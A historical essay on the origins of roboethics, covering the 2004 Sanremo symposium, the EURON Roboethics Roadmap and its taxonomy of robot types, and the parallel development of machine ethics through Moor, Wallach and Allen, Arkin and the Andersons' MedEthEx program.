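# Roboethics and machine ethics: the 2004 Sanremo symposium, the EURON Roadmap and the parallel movement

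## The origins of roboethics and the Sanremo symposium, 2001–2005

Roboethics is a branch of applied ethics, like bioethics, and concerns what the people who design, build and use robots ought to do. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio named the field and launched it at a symposium in Sanremo in January 2004. In the same years, other researchers developed machine ethics, the study and building of machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions.

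Around the time of the symposium, Veruggio gave a short example to the Italian magazine *Panorama*, and the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, an Italian foundation that works on responsibility in innovation, reprinted it. A robot sent on a mission kills a man. Is the machine to blame, or its designer, or its builder? A roboethicist would look at the people involved and ask whether the designers tested the robot enough, whether anyone should have sent it there, and who has to answer for the death. Someone working in machine ethics would ask how to write the control software so that the robot detects the danger to the man and stops.

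Someone is morally responsible for an action if they can rightly be praised or blamed for it. An artificial moral agent is a machine that can make, or act on, moral decisions, though writers disagree about how much understanding this takes. *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) summarizes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that an artificial agent can do good or evil without necessarily having free will, mental states or responsibility. Veruggio (2015), in *Roboetica*, told a conference that a robot would count as a moral agent only if it had a conscience and chose freely, with full comprehension of the consequences. He called such a robot hypothetical. Existing robots, on his view, are tools with no knowledge of the choices their makers built into them, so the makers bear the moral responsibility. Neither view requires blaming an existing robot that does harm, although Floridi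 could call it an agent of evil and Veruggio could not.

In his 2015 slides, Veruggio uses "robot ethics" as another name for machine ethics, whereas many other authors use the term for every ethical question about robots.

### Technoethics and the coining of a word

Public argument about the dangers of robots began before the subject had a name. Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, recalled a 2000 *Wired* article in which Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. The nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat, a Nobel laureate, worried about intelligent robots that could copy themselves without control. J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute, an American technology think tank, argued by contrast that if people can build machines that are morally better than themselves, they have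 a duty to do it. All three were writing about what robots might become, and none offered practical guidance to working engineers.

José María Galván, a professor of theology at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, worked with Paolo Dario, who directed the Arts Lab at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. Their collaboration produced "technoethics", Galván's term for the ethical dimension of technology, which he presented in 2001 at an Italian–Japanese workshop on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. Dario argued that engineers, who had traditionally built industrial robots for specialized, technical users, now had to build robots that cooperate with people in general. He thought Europe's humanist culture was a solid base for this work. Galván presented the idea of technoethics at the roboticists' main international conference in 2002 and published it in their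 professional society's magazine in December 2003.

Galván's article argues that there are things machines can never do. *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, by Veruggio and his colleague Fiorella Operto, who organized the Sanremo symposium with him, quotes the argument with approval. Galván reasoned that human beings can use symbols because they have free will, which transcends time and space. A machine cannot imitate an activity that nobody can measure in time and space, he argued, so it cannot have what free will makes possible. The argument depends on the premise that free will lies outside time and space, and a reader who takes free will to be something brains do has no reason to grant it. But the conclusion suited an ethics of engineers, because if a robot can never choose freely, the blame for what it does can never pass to it from the people behind it.

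Veruggio was an electronic engineer who had designed fail-safe control systems for Italian railway stations before joining the National Research Council in Genoa, where he founded a robotics laboratory in 1989. According to *The Pransky interview*, he led the first Italian underwater robotics campaigns in Antarctica, in 1993, 1997 and 2001, and one in the Arctic in 2002. During the 2001 and 2002 expeditions he also ran experiments in controlling robots over the internet, with live sessions for Italian schools. In 2000 he had founded an association, Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics), to teach robotics to young people and the wider public. Pransky traces the idea of roboethics to this teaching work, not to any incident with a robot.

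Veruggio says he coined the word in 2002. The Roadmap of 2006 gives that date, and he repeated it in *Twenty Years of Roboethics*. He has also said that the word was previously in no encyclopedia and that Google did not find it. The Fondazione Giannino Bassetti was already calling *roboetica* his neologism within months of the symposium, so the attribution is at least that old. The year 2002 is harder to check, because the accounts that give it depend on him or credit him without further evidence. The word's official debut was public and is easy to date; Veruggio (2010), in *Roboethics*, places it at Sanremo in 2004.

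He chose the word partly for its echo of "bioethics". The Roadmap adds the more ambitious reason that naming a thing gives it reality. It cites the Latin tag *nomina sunt consequentia rerum*, which actually means the reverse, that names follow from things. Still, the name was useful in practice, because roboticists who would have ignored a general discussion of technology and values could hardly dismiss one with their own field in its title.

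The definition that Veruggio dates to 2002 describes roboethics as an applied ethics that develops scientific, cultural and technical tools which different social groups and beliefs can share. The tools are meant to encourage the development of robotics for the good of society and individuals, and to help prevent its misuse against humankind. Defining an ethics partly by the promotion of its own subject is unusual, and the worry is that people committed to encouraging robotics will find it hard to conclude that some robot should not exist. This worry is only partly borne out in Veruggio's case. In a 2015 talk he opposed giving any robot a "licence to kill", and he insisted that the question of whether to allow such machines comes before when and how.

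Veruggio justified starting before anything had gone wrong by comparing robotics with nuclear physics and genetic engineering. In 2005 he wrote that both fields had faced the ethical consequences of their research only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", and that in many countries a shocked public then demanded that scientists halt the applications or accept strict controls. In an interview with Hankins (2008), Operto said that scientists in critical fields began to consider the social effects of their work only after the physicists' debate over the atomic bombing of Japan. Veruggio told *Panorama* that he did not want roboticists to wake up only after they had caused some disaster.

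The comparison supports a moral argument, that engineers should think about harm before they cause it, and a prudential one, that a field that does so may also keep its freedom to work. Neither argument depends on robots being as dangerous as bombs. The comparison is less useful for judging whether early reflection would work, since it includes no case in which scientists reflected in time and avoided the harm. Veruggio and Operto later argued for trying anyway. They argued that economic, political and social forces steer robotics, and that an engineer who abstains leaves the choice to the strongest of them, which they took to be multinational corporations.

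### Two days at Villa Nobel

On 21 January 2004 the organizers announced the symposium at a press conference in Palazzo Madama, the seat of the Italian Senate in Rome. Franco Asciutti, who chaired the Senate committee for education, culture and research, opened the press conference, and Galván and Veruggio spoke. The symposium took place on 30 and 31 January at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, where Alfred Nobel spent his last years.

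Veruggio's Scuola di Robotica led the organization of the symposium, in collaboration with Dario's Arts Lab and the theological institute that Galván directed at the Holy Cross, according to the school's closing report, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004). Dario and Galván were also the two men behind technoethics. The guests were mostly roboticists, many of them eminent. Hirochika Inoue, one of the fathers of Japanese humanoid robots, led the Japanese delegation, and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Sidney Perkowitz came from the United States. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists also took part, and local students helped the speakers with translation.

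*Roboethics*, a history by IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, records the session titles. The titles cover why robotics needed an ethics, the ethics of artificial intelligence, humanoids, robots as helpers, robots that go beyond human beings, the difficulties of living alongside robots, and what robots could do for the planet.

Much of the second day was about robots in medicine and in the care of disabled and elderly people. In 2022, Veruggio remembered the debate as full of "dreams and hopes", with much talk of useful tasks for robots and some argument over whether robotics was a new science.

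The organizer's closing report covers the telegram from Italy's president, Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, who praised the meeting as a contribution to a "new humanism", the letter from the minister of research, the gala dinner at the casino and the national television crews. It includes very little of what anyone argued. The press did take an interest in the symposium. In May, the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti (2004) reported that the science journalist Sylvie Coyaud had interviewed the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling about autonomous machines during the event.

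The final round table produced two practical proposals. Kazuo Tanie, president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, proposed a special committee on roboethics within the society. Henrik Christensen, coordinator of EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, proposed a workshop. These proposals mattered more than the speeches because Tanie and Christensen each headed an organization to which roboticists already belonged, so work on roboethics could continue within the existing profession.

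The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three attitudes among the participants during the two days of debate, which Veruggio reported in his 2005 paper. Some roboticists had no interest in ethics. They regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others cared about short-term questions. They spoke of "good" and "bad" in terms of existing cultural values, and wanted robots that respect social conventions and help people such as the elderly. A third group thought about long-term, global questions such as the digital divide between rich and poor countries or between young and old. They wondered whether industrialized countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to the rest of the world.

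The first version of Cerqui's scheme included two criticisms. According to the 2005 paper, the values behind the short-term attitude are relative and belong to present-day industrialized countries. Even the long-term group did not openly ask what robots are for, although the question was implicit in their concerns. *La nascita della Roboetica*, Veruggio's Italian text of the same paper, spells out the unasked questions as who will benefit and why do it. Both criticisms were gone when Veruggio restated the three attitudes in the Roadmap a year later, which left a neutral list. The restated scheme also described "the robotics community" rather than the debate at one symposium. Neither version is based on a count or survey, so the scheme cannot show how many roboticists held each view. It is best read as one trained observer's impression of the symposium's participants. Probably the most telling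 detail is that some of them were indifferent to ethics even though they had chosen to attend a meeting on it.

### Fukuoka, the IEEE committee and Barcelona

Less than a month after Sanremo, on 25 February 2004, participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, issued the World Robot Declaration. Veruggio counted it among the "important steps towards roboethics", though it was a separate event with a different tone. The signatories expected next-generation robots to be partners that coexist with human beings, assist them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. They also called for standards that would make the public more willing to accept robots, and for public bodies to introduce them. The main points set no duties for designers and name no uses to avoid. The setting helps explain this, since the year before, Japan had made the Fukuoka area a special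 zone for testing robots, on the principle that people would learn more from trying them out than from regulating them in advance.

The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society acted on Tanie's proposal the same year by setting up a Technical Committee on Roboethics, which later changed its name. Its first members were Tanie from Japan, Arkin from the United States and Dario from Europe. IRI quotes the committee's founding statement, which lists three concerns: unintended uses of robotics research in war, the preservation of "human integrity" when people interact with robotic or bionic systems, and the development of the concept of robot ethics itself. The first two concern how people use robots and how robots affect them, while the third was broad enough to cover almost any topic, including the morals of machines.

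The committee's first workshop took place in Barcelona on 18 April 2005, at the society's annual conference, where it reached engineers who had not come to hear about ethics. Veruggio opened the program of seven talks with the birth of roboethics, and Roberto Cordeschi and Guglielmo Tamburrini discussed its relation to scientific method. Three case studies followed: Arkin on warfare, Dario on research that joins the human body to machines, and Takanori Shibata on robots that appear to have emotions. Atsuo Takanishi compared how people in Japan and Europe see robots, and Galván returned to technoethics.

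In his talk Veruggio asked whether roboethics was a matter for each scientist's conscience or for institutions. He leaned towards institutions, and his model was the European Commission, which already required every research proposal to include a section on the ethical issues it raised. He then listed the areas that needed study. Robots might take jobs, and people might come to depend on them more harmfully than on television or video games. Surgeons might attend to the technology at the expense of the patient. Patents might make robots too expensive for many of the people they could help. War might become easier to start once the side with robots no longer had to fear for its own soldiers, and terrorists might use robots too. The last area was law, where he returned to the problem he had put to *Panorama* of who is responsible for what a robot does. In the Italian text, the candidates are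 the designer, the user and the robot. The list does not include how to give a robot moral rules of its own.

The workshop Christensen had suggested took longer to happen. In 2005, EURON agreed to fund a working meeting on roboethics that Scuola di Robotica had proposed with Dario's institute and a French robotics laboratory. The meeting's main task was to write a roadmap for the field. Veruggio announced in Barcelona that it would take place in Rome that October, but it took place in Genoa at the end of February 2006.

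## The EURON Roboethics Roadmap and its focus on human designers, 2005–2008

EURON used roadmaps to plan its research. Its main technical roadmap reviewed the state of robotics, identified obstacles to progress and outlined a timetable for the next 20 years. Veruggio treated the Roboethics Roadmap, which came out of the Genoa meeting, as part of the same planning exercise. The format suited engineers, who could look up the problems for each type of robot, but it left little room for sustained argument. The Roboethics Roadmap is weakest on the questions that require such argument.

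### The week in Genoa

The organizers chose participants for their previous work on technoethics or roboethics, their cross-cultural attitude and their interest in applied ethics. These criteria probably made for a productive week, but they also favoured people who already agreed that robotics needed an ethics. The indifferent roboticists whom Cerqui had noticed at Sanremo were less likely to be chosen, though they are the people who most need to be persuaded of a professional ethics.

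Participants settled the program by email. Each prepared a major contribution on their own field and a few more on topics that interested them, even outside their expertise. They met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006, and the chairs of the IEEE committee on roboethics met separately during the sessions. Scuola di Robotica then edited the results and material from Sanremo, Barcelona and several other conferences into a 42-page document, which lists more than 50 contributors from the sciences and the humanities.

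Release 1.1, of July 2006, is marked "restricted circulation" on every page. The restriction can't have mattered much, because Veruggio published most of the framework within months. He presented it to specialists in humanoid robots in a conference paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, and in December he and Operto published a similar account in the *International Review of Information Ethics*.

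Veruggio ruled out making the Roadmap a survey of robotics, because the field was changing almost daily and professional bodies were already mapping it. He also ruled out a list of questions and answers, because there were no easy answers, and a declaration of principles, because nobody had appointed the participants as a committee entitled to issue one. The document still lists thirteen "principles to be followed in Roboethics", among them human dignity, informed consent, privacy and responsibility towards the biosphere. These are general enough to fit most sciences, and the editors do not explain what to do when two of them conflict.

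Veruggio held to this caution in a later article for The Engineer, a British magazine. He welcomed the news that South Korea was drawing up an ethical charter for robots but expected the work to take a long time. He wrote that a charter should contain answers, and people working in roboethics were still identifying the real questions.

### Why the designers came first

Veruggio limited the Roadmap's scope to about ten years, the period over which he thought the contributors could reasonably infer developments from existing robots. He therefore considered it premature to examine consciousness, free will, dignity or emotions in robots, and he left out the debates on whether people should treat robots as slaves or grant them rights. In a later interview with him and Operto, Veruggio added a moral reason for leaving out those debates, saying that people should secure human rights for every human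 being before discussing robots' rights.

He also made the document an "open work", which others would correct as technology and society changed. He wanted parliaments, universities, laboratories, ethics committees, professional bodies, industry, schools and the media to take part, and called this a "grassroots" experiment. The list includes only institutions and leaves out patients, factory workers and the families who would live with the robots, although many of the problems in the Roadmap affect them.

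Veruggio wrote that the Roadmap's target was "not the robot and its artificial ethics" but the human ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, a choice that gave roboethics its character. He knew of papers proposing that robots' decisions should have moral values, and the reading list includes several. He left this subject out of the first release partly because of the ten-year horizon and partly because military robots, terrorism, and implants that repair or augment the human body seemed urgent and serious enough to need their own investigation.

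Veruggio also made a stronger claim. He wrote that unless roboethics first takes deep root in society, the premises for putting an artificial ethics into robots' control systems will be missing. This makes artificial ethics depend on roboethics, rather than just placing it later in the order of study. His only support was to call this "absolutely clear". He repeated the sentence in the later interview, changing "absolutely clear" to "clear", and again gave no argument.

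The two reasons he gives don't establish this dependence. Urgency can justify spending a week in Genoa on military robots, but it doesn't show that other researchers would fail if they worked on moral software in the meantime. The time horizon supports the dependence even less. Conscious robots may have been far more than ten years away in 2006, but a programmer can write moral rules for a machine without consciousness. Suppose a rescue robot finds two trapped people and can reach only one in time. Its designers have to give it a way to choose or leave the choice to accident, and the robot doesn't need free will to follow their rule.

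A better argument for Veruggio's order is that somebody has to decide which rule the rescue robot will follow. The Roadmap includes the question of which kind of ethics is correct for robotics, and notes that cultures differ over privacy, human dignity and life itself. If engineers settle these questions alone, the robot will apply their values, or their employer's, to other people. Installing a moral rule is also a design decision, and designers have to answer for it as they do for any other. Human ethics therefore comes first in the sense that a robot's makers need a rule they can defend before they install it.

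But this better argument doesn't require a whole society to absorb roboethics before research on artificial ethics begins. The two could proceed together, and by trying to write moral rules, engineers might learn what their society has not yet decided.

After the Roadmap, Veruggio gave a different kind of reason in an article in The Engineer. He explained that roboethics is human-centred because having an ethics requires a person with free will and the freedom to act, and robots have neither. Unlike the time horizon, this reason is not tied to a particular period. It concerns only who can have an ethics, so a designer could accept it completely and still build moral constraints into a machine.

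Some philosophers rejected the premise too. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011) reproduces an abstract in which John Sullins argued that a robot could be a real moral agent without being a person. The robot would need significant autonomy from its programmers and operators. People would have to be able to explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm, and it would have to behave in a way that showed it understood its responsibility to others. The last condition is demanding enough that Sullins's argument and Veruggio's caution about the next ten years could both be right.

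### Four views of what a robot is

The case for focusing on designers depends partly on what a robot is, and the Roadmap presents four views on that question without choosing among them.

On the first view, robots are only machines, however sophisticated, and will never have consciousness, free will or more autonomy than the designer gave them. Veruggio attributes this view to "many" people but cites nobody. He adds that, on this view, roboethics resembles the applied ethics of any other branch of engineering.

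Galván, who holds the second view, sees technology, like language, as one of the ways humans distinguish themselves from animals. He considers a humanoid robot a symbolic device that people make to extend their innate powers and to act with charity and good intentions, so it has an ethical dimension from the start.

For the third, the Roadmap cites Floridi, who argues that artificial agents can do good or evil without having minds. They can also be moral patients, meaning that others can do good or evil to them. Floridi speaks of "mind-less morality" because it avoids the old dispute over whether machines have mental states.

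The fourth view, from J. Storrs Hall, is that robots will be a new species with a rational mind and "unshaken morality", that they will exceed human beings morally as well as intellectually, and that their creators will be better for having created them.

The focus on designers fits the first two views. If a robot is only a machine, the ethics must belong to its designers, and if its ethical dimension comes from the people who made it, it makes sense to examine their intentions. Hall's new species lies outside the ten-year horizon. Floridi's view is harder to reconcile with the focus on designers because it applies to ordinary software of 2006. A reader who accepts it has no reason to call the ethics of artificial agents premature, though Floridi's view can also leave responsibility with human beings.

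### Eight types of robot

The largest part of the Roadmap is a taxonomy of robots. The editors took the classification in EURON's technical roadmap, made a few changes, and grouped robots that raise similar problems in their contact with society. They wanted to analyse "the current situation rather than the imaginable". The Roadmap describes each of the eight types, then lists benefits, problems and recommendations. The table gives one example from each list.

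| Type of robot | A benefit | A problem | A recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Help with very difficult tasks | People may become attached to them or feel subordinate | Let operators limit a robot's autonomy |
| Advanced production systems | They take over dangerous and dehumanizing jobs | Lost jobs | Welfare policies that help workers retrain |
| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Better quality of life | Addiction to technology | Monitor the mental health of lonely people in automated homes |
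| Network robotics | A team can work on after losing most of its parts | Hackers | Update international standards on fault tolerance |
| Outdoor robotics | Rescue work after earthquakes and explosions | Conversion of civilian robots to military use or terrorism | Research on how robots affect nature |
| Health care and quality of life | Faster recovery from surgery | A breakdown during surgery could kill | A joint committee with bioethicists |
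| Military robotics | Fewer deaths in the army that has the robots | Unpredictable behaviour in machines that learn | Public debate |
| Edutainment | Toys that could help autistic children | Children may confuse the real and the imaginary | Psychologists should monitor the effects of robot toys |

The recommendations often don't address the problems listed beside them. None of those for outdoor robots deals specifically with turning a civilian robot into a weapon. The editors list liability for a robot's "misbehaviours or crimes" as a problem in three chapters, on home, networked and military robots, but don't recommend a way to assign it in any of them. Yet Veruggio had introduced roboethics to the readers of *Panorama* with this question.

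The chapter on humanoids goes furthest towards practical rules. The editors saw humanoids as combining nearly all the features of other robots and therefore nearly all the problems. They expected humanoids to work as carers, babysitters, office clerks and museum guides, and worried about unemployment, confusion and panic among people around them, and criminals taking control of them. They also pointed out that a humanoid could become a powerful tool for controlling people long before any robot became conscious, which is a good argument for starting with human conduct.

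Their remedy was to set up working groups inside standards committees to study technical and legal rules on five subjects. For safety, operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. For security, hardware and software keys should prevent illegal or inappropriate use. A recorder like an aircraft's black box should document what the robot does. Each robot should have identification and serial numbers, as cars do. Encryption and passwords should protect the sensitive data robots gather.

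These features of the machine help people make judgements, but none of them requires the machine itself to weigh moral considerations. If a care robot injured a patient, the number would identify the robot, the recorder would show what it did, and the security system might help reveal whether a stranger had interfered. Investigators could then look for the responsible person.

An operator can limit a robot's autonomy only if someone suspects it might misbehave, and according to the same chapter, designers can't always predict how a learning robot will behave. A recorder in someone's home is also a surveillance device. The editors mention "privacy vs. traceability of actions" early in the Roadmap as an issue on which cultures differ, but they recommend both safeguards for humanoids without discussing the conflict.

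De Pagter (2023), writing about European policy on robots and artificial intelligence, noted that the early work lacked detail but already included reliability, predictability, traceability, safety and security. This is a fair description of the humanoids chapter. He is less fair in saying that the work was based on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Veruggio quotes the laws in the Roadmap but then asks whether they could ever become the ethics of robots, and the taxonomy does not use them.

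### Military robots

The military chapter fills little more than a page. It covers intelligent weapons, robot soldiers, and "superhumans", meaning soldiers made stronger and faster by exoskeletons and artificial sensors. The idea behind robot soldiers is that a humanoid could replace a human one-for-one in a town or building, with no change to the surroundings or the rules of engagement.

The editors list "unemotional behaviour, potentially more ethical than humans" among the benefits but give no source or explanation. Plausibly, a robot without fear or anger would not kill in panic or for revenge, but it could still shoot a civilian by mistake. To behave more ethically than a soldier, it would have to tell civilians from combatants and follow rules about whom it may harm, and somebody would have to build those rules in. The benefit therefore depends on the artificial ethics that Veruggio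 had set aside at the start. It is also hard to reconcile with the first problem on the facing list, that robots can't manage the unstructured complexity of a hostile setting.

More strangely, the military chapter does not list the use of military robots against populations without such technology, which Veruggio had named as one of the urgent problems when explaining his focus on human beings. The problems it does list include liability, unpredictability, dehumanized super-soldiers and the psychological strain of serving beside robots. The people on the other side appear only indirectly. The recommendations are public debate, more critical thinking among roboticists on military projects, and working groups on compliance with international regulations.

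Veruggio himself took a firmer position. In the interview he gave with Operto, he insisted that in civilized societies only human beings, never automatic mechanisms, may decide the fate of other human beings. He also gave practical reasons. Robots of the time could not recognize friends, bystanders and enemies as well as people can, enemies might hack them, and no program is free of bugs, which he considered more serious in an armed robot than in a word processor. He concluded that no nation should grant robots a licence to kill without a thorough international debate.

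### What followed

The Roadmap ends with four recommendations. It recommends that the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, take up roboethics. It also recommends an interdisciplinary community along the lines of bioethics committees, a special interest group inside EURON, and more discussion among the public.

A community did form, largely around the IEEE committee, which held another workshop at the society's annual conference in Rome in April 2007, where release 1.2 of the Roadmap circulated. De Pagter judges, however, that European policy-makers paid only marginal attention to the ethics of robots before 2015, when the Roadmap's ten-year period was nearly over.

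The most substantial work of the period came from Ethicbots, a project funded by the European Union from 2005 to 2008, which researchers had presented during the Atelier. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a coordinator in Naples led the project, which covered three ways of joining humans with artificial systems: software agents, robots in human surroundings, and bionic devices inside the body. Its stated aim was to shift attention from limiting research to encouraging and guiding responsible research. This aim is close to Veruggio's definition of roboethics and raises the same worry.

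Ethicbots had a procedure for analysing cases, which the Roadmap lacked. In the interview, Veruggio says that researchers picked cases such as surgical robots or robots that learn. They first examined the technology, including its risks and how predictable its behaviour was. They then brought in shared ethical assumptions from human rights documents, such as liberty and human dignity, followed by the cultural assumptions of European societies. Finally, they checked the results against existing regulations. In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008), Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues, some of whom worked on Ethicbots, had found that few ethical regulations mentioned robots explicitly but that a vast number might apply to them.

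The case studies appeared as *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies*, by Weber, Capurro and colleagues (2008), and a companion volume made recommendations for EU policy. Veruggio quotes one of the project's conclusions, which is more permissive than his own view of armed robots. The project concluded that ethics does not demand human approval of a robot's every action. People should rank as high in the chain of control as analyses of risks, costs and benefits allow, and any robot permitted to override or bypass them needs a systematic ethical evaluation. This is sensible for a robot vacuum cleaner, but for a weapon much depends on who does the cost-benefit analysis, and Veruggio's simpler rule protects people better.

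The Roadmap reached its widest professional audience through the 2008 *Springer Handbook of Robotics*, the field's standard reference work. According to the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti (2009), the handbook had 165 authors, took six years to produce and won two awards from American academic publishers. Veruggio and Operto wrote its chapter on roboethics and based their taxonomy of sensitive areas on the Roadmap, leaving deeper treatment to further studies. The chapter stayed in the second edition of 2016, with the roboticist George Bekey as a third author.

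Peter Asaro made the clearest challenge to the focus on designers in the December 2006 journal issue that also carried Veruggio and Operto's article. He distinguished the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. He argued that the best approach would address all three, because a robot is part of a system that includes people and institutions. He placed machines on a continuum from amoral devices to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might move gradually as they gained abilities. If so, no clear date separates a period for human ethics from a later one for artificial ethics. Asaro still shared Veruggio's practical concern with stopping robots from doing harm and people from escaping responsibility for it, and he thought legal theory would help more than moral theory.

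A partial reply comes from Capurro's survey, in which he judged that the questions people already faced in dealing with robots were less ambitious theoretically than creating moral machines but more important in practice. This supports the Roadmap's priorities, but not its claim of dependence. In the interview, Veruggio replied by separating two schools. The one he called "Robot-Ethics" studied the technical safety procedures to put into robots, while roboethics was a human ethics and had nothing to do with an "ethical chip". That description reduces the rival school to safety engineering, which is much less than Asaro had in mind. Veruggio later replaced the two schools with a scheme of three levels.

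## How machine ethics and roboethics defined each other, 2005–2012

In the summer of 2006, when release 1.1 of the Roadmap appeared, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on machine ethics. One of its articles, *Why Machine Ethics?* by Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), opens with a runaway trolley and then describes an out-of-control driverless train that can take either of two tracks, one with five workers on it and the other with a child. The philosopher Colin Allen and his co-authors asked whether people would want the train's software to take that difference into account. They said it was not too soon to start work on machines that make moral decisions. Veruggio had just left this subject out of the Roadmap, partly because he thought it was too soon.

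### The founding works of machine ethics

Allen came to the subject from research on animal minds. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), he stressed that he was not an ethicist and said he had recruited his colleague Gary Varner, who was one, to help with an article. His first question was the technical one of whether a computer could calculate what Kant's or Bentham's moral theory requires.

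In the article, published in 2000, Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser considered a "moral Turing Test". An interrogator reads paired descriptions of a person's action and a machine's, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. The three saw that matching human beings might be too low a standard. A machine that always acted better than people could also fail, because it would be easy to pick out.

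The first international symposium on machine ethics was held in 2005, under the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). On the AAAI website, the organizers distinguish machine ethics, which concerns how machines behave towards people and other machines, from computer ethics, which covers matters such as hacking and software property. The contents list from AAAI (2005) has 19 papers, on subjects including a utilitarian household robot, Asimov's laws and the legal status of machines. One is called "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us", apparently in reply to the Bill Joy article that had also worried Veruggio.

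James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the field a useful vocabulary in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or honesty built into their design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in many situations, work out what to do and find reasonable solutions when principles conflict. Full ethical agents have these abilities as well as consciousness, intentions and free will, as normal adults do.

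Moor recommended aiming for explicit ethical agents. He argued that a machine might not need consciousness to make good moral decisions, just as a chess program doesn't need it to make good moves. Ethics lacks the agreed test of success that chess has, which weakens the comparison. Moor's own test was whether a robot could justify its decisions as persuasively as a good human decision-maker.

Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) brought these ideas to a general audience. They aimed at "functional morality", in which a machine monitors its behaviour for harms it may cause and duties it may neglect. They distinguished top-down methods, which program an ethical theory into the machine, from bottom-up methods, in which the machine learns or evolves its behaviour, and they also considered hybrids. They concluded that top-down theories were unworkable for real-time decisions. Peter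 Danielson, who had written about virtuous robots in 1992, reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* and thought they had given up on top-down theories too early. He pointed to two researchers who had written a logic program implementing a principle that fits most people's judgements about trolley cases.

### How independent the two movements were

Roboethics and machine ethics had different founders and held separate meetings, but reading lists suggest that at least the roboethicists knew of the other field's work. Veruggio and his fellow editors listed James Gips's "Towards the Ethical Robot" and Danielson's *Artificial Morality*, each twice. They also listed Floridi and J. W. Sanders on the morality of artificial agents, a 2002 piece by Wallach on creating an artificial moral agent, and Hall's *Ethics for Machines* (2000). Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped organize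 the 2005 symposium, credit Hall with introducing the term "machine ethics".

Five of the twelve works that Allen and colleagues cite in *Why Machine Ethics?* are also on the Roadmap's list, including those by Gips, Danielson, and Floridi and Sanders. The two movements therefore had common sources. But the list leaves out both the 2000 paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser and the 2005 symposium, so the Roadmap's editors seem to have known the early thinkers better than they knew the organized field.

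There is much less evidence that machine ethicists read roboethicists. Allen and colleagues do not cite Veruggio, and none of the symposium's titles contains the word "roboethics". A timeline in *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) runs from a humanoid that Leonardo da Vinci designed to the Andersons' own robot, but omits Sanremo. Its entry for 2004 is the Andersons' proposal to program ethical principles into robots.

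Ronald Arkin is the clearest exception to the separation. He had attended Sanremo, joined the first IEEE committee on roboethics and spoken about warfare in Barcelona. In 2007 he published a design for lethal military robots with an "ethical governor" meant to keep their use of force within the laws of war. Danielson saw two advantages in this approach. Arkin could avoid disputes between moral theories by relying on rules that nations had already agreed, and because a robot is expendable, it has no right of self-defence to weigh against a non-combatant's life.

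The second advantage offers one way to understand the Roadmap's unexplained suggestion that military robots might be more ethical than people. The editors name no source for that suggestion, though it may have come from Arkin, since the chairs of the roboethics committee met during the week in Genoa. His later work also counts against Veruggio's claim that artificial ethics must wait until roboethics has taken root in society, because Arkin started turning rules that people had made for people into software. That work does not settle whether anyone should deploy the result. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Danielson cites, called for a ban because a few soldiers could not properly oversee the large numbers of robots that military planners had in mind.

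### The medication-reminder robot

The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, built the example that best shows what machine ethicists were trying to do. They started with Jeremy, a program named after Bentham. A user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would give each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this was. The program multiplied the two figures and added up the results for everyone affected. The Andersons gave up the theory behind Jeremy because it could justify killing one person to save five.

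Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, so they tried to learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

Their program, MedEthEx, advises a health worker whose patient has refused treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores each option from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction) on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. In one case, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die. On autonomy, accepting scores +2 because the decision is fully his own,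 while trying again scores −1. On avoiding harm, accepting scores −2, while trying again scores +2 if it would probably save him. In that case, a simple sum of the scores for these two duties favours trying again by 1 to 0.

But the ethicists' answer is to accept his decision. The researchers concluded that even weighting the duties differently could not capture how they relate to one another. Their program instead looks for a logical rule to determine when one action is ethically preferable to another. It needed only four of the 18 possible cases to learn a rule that covered the rest.

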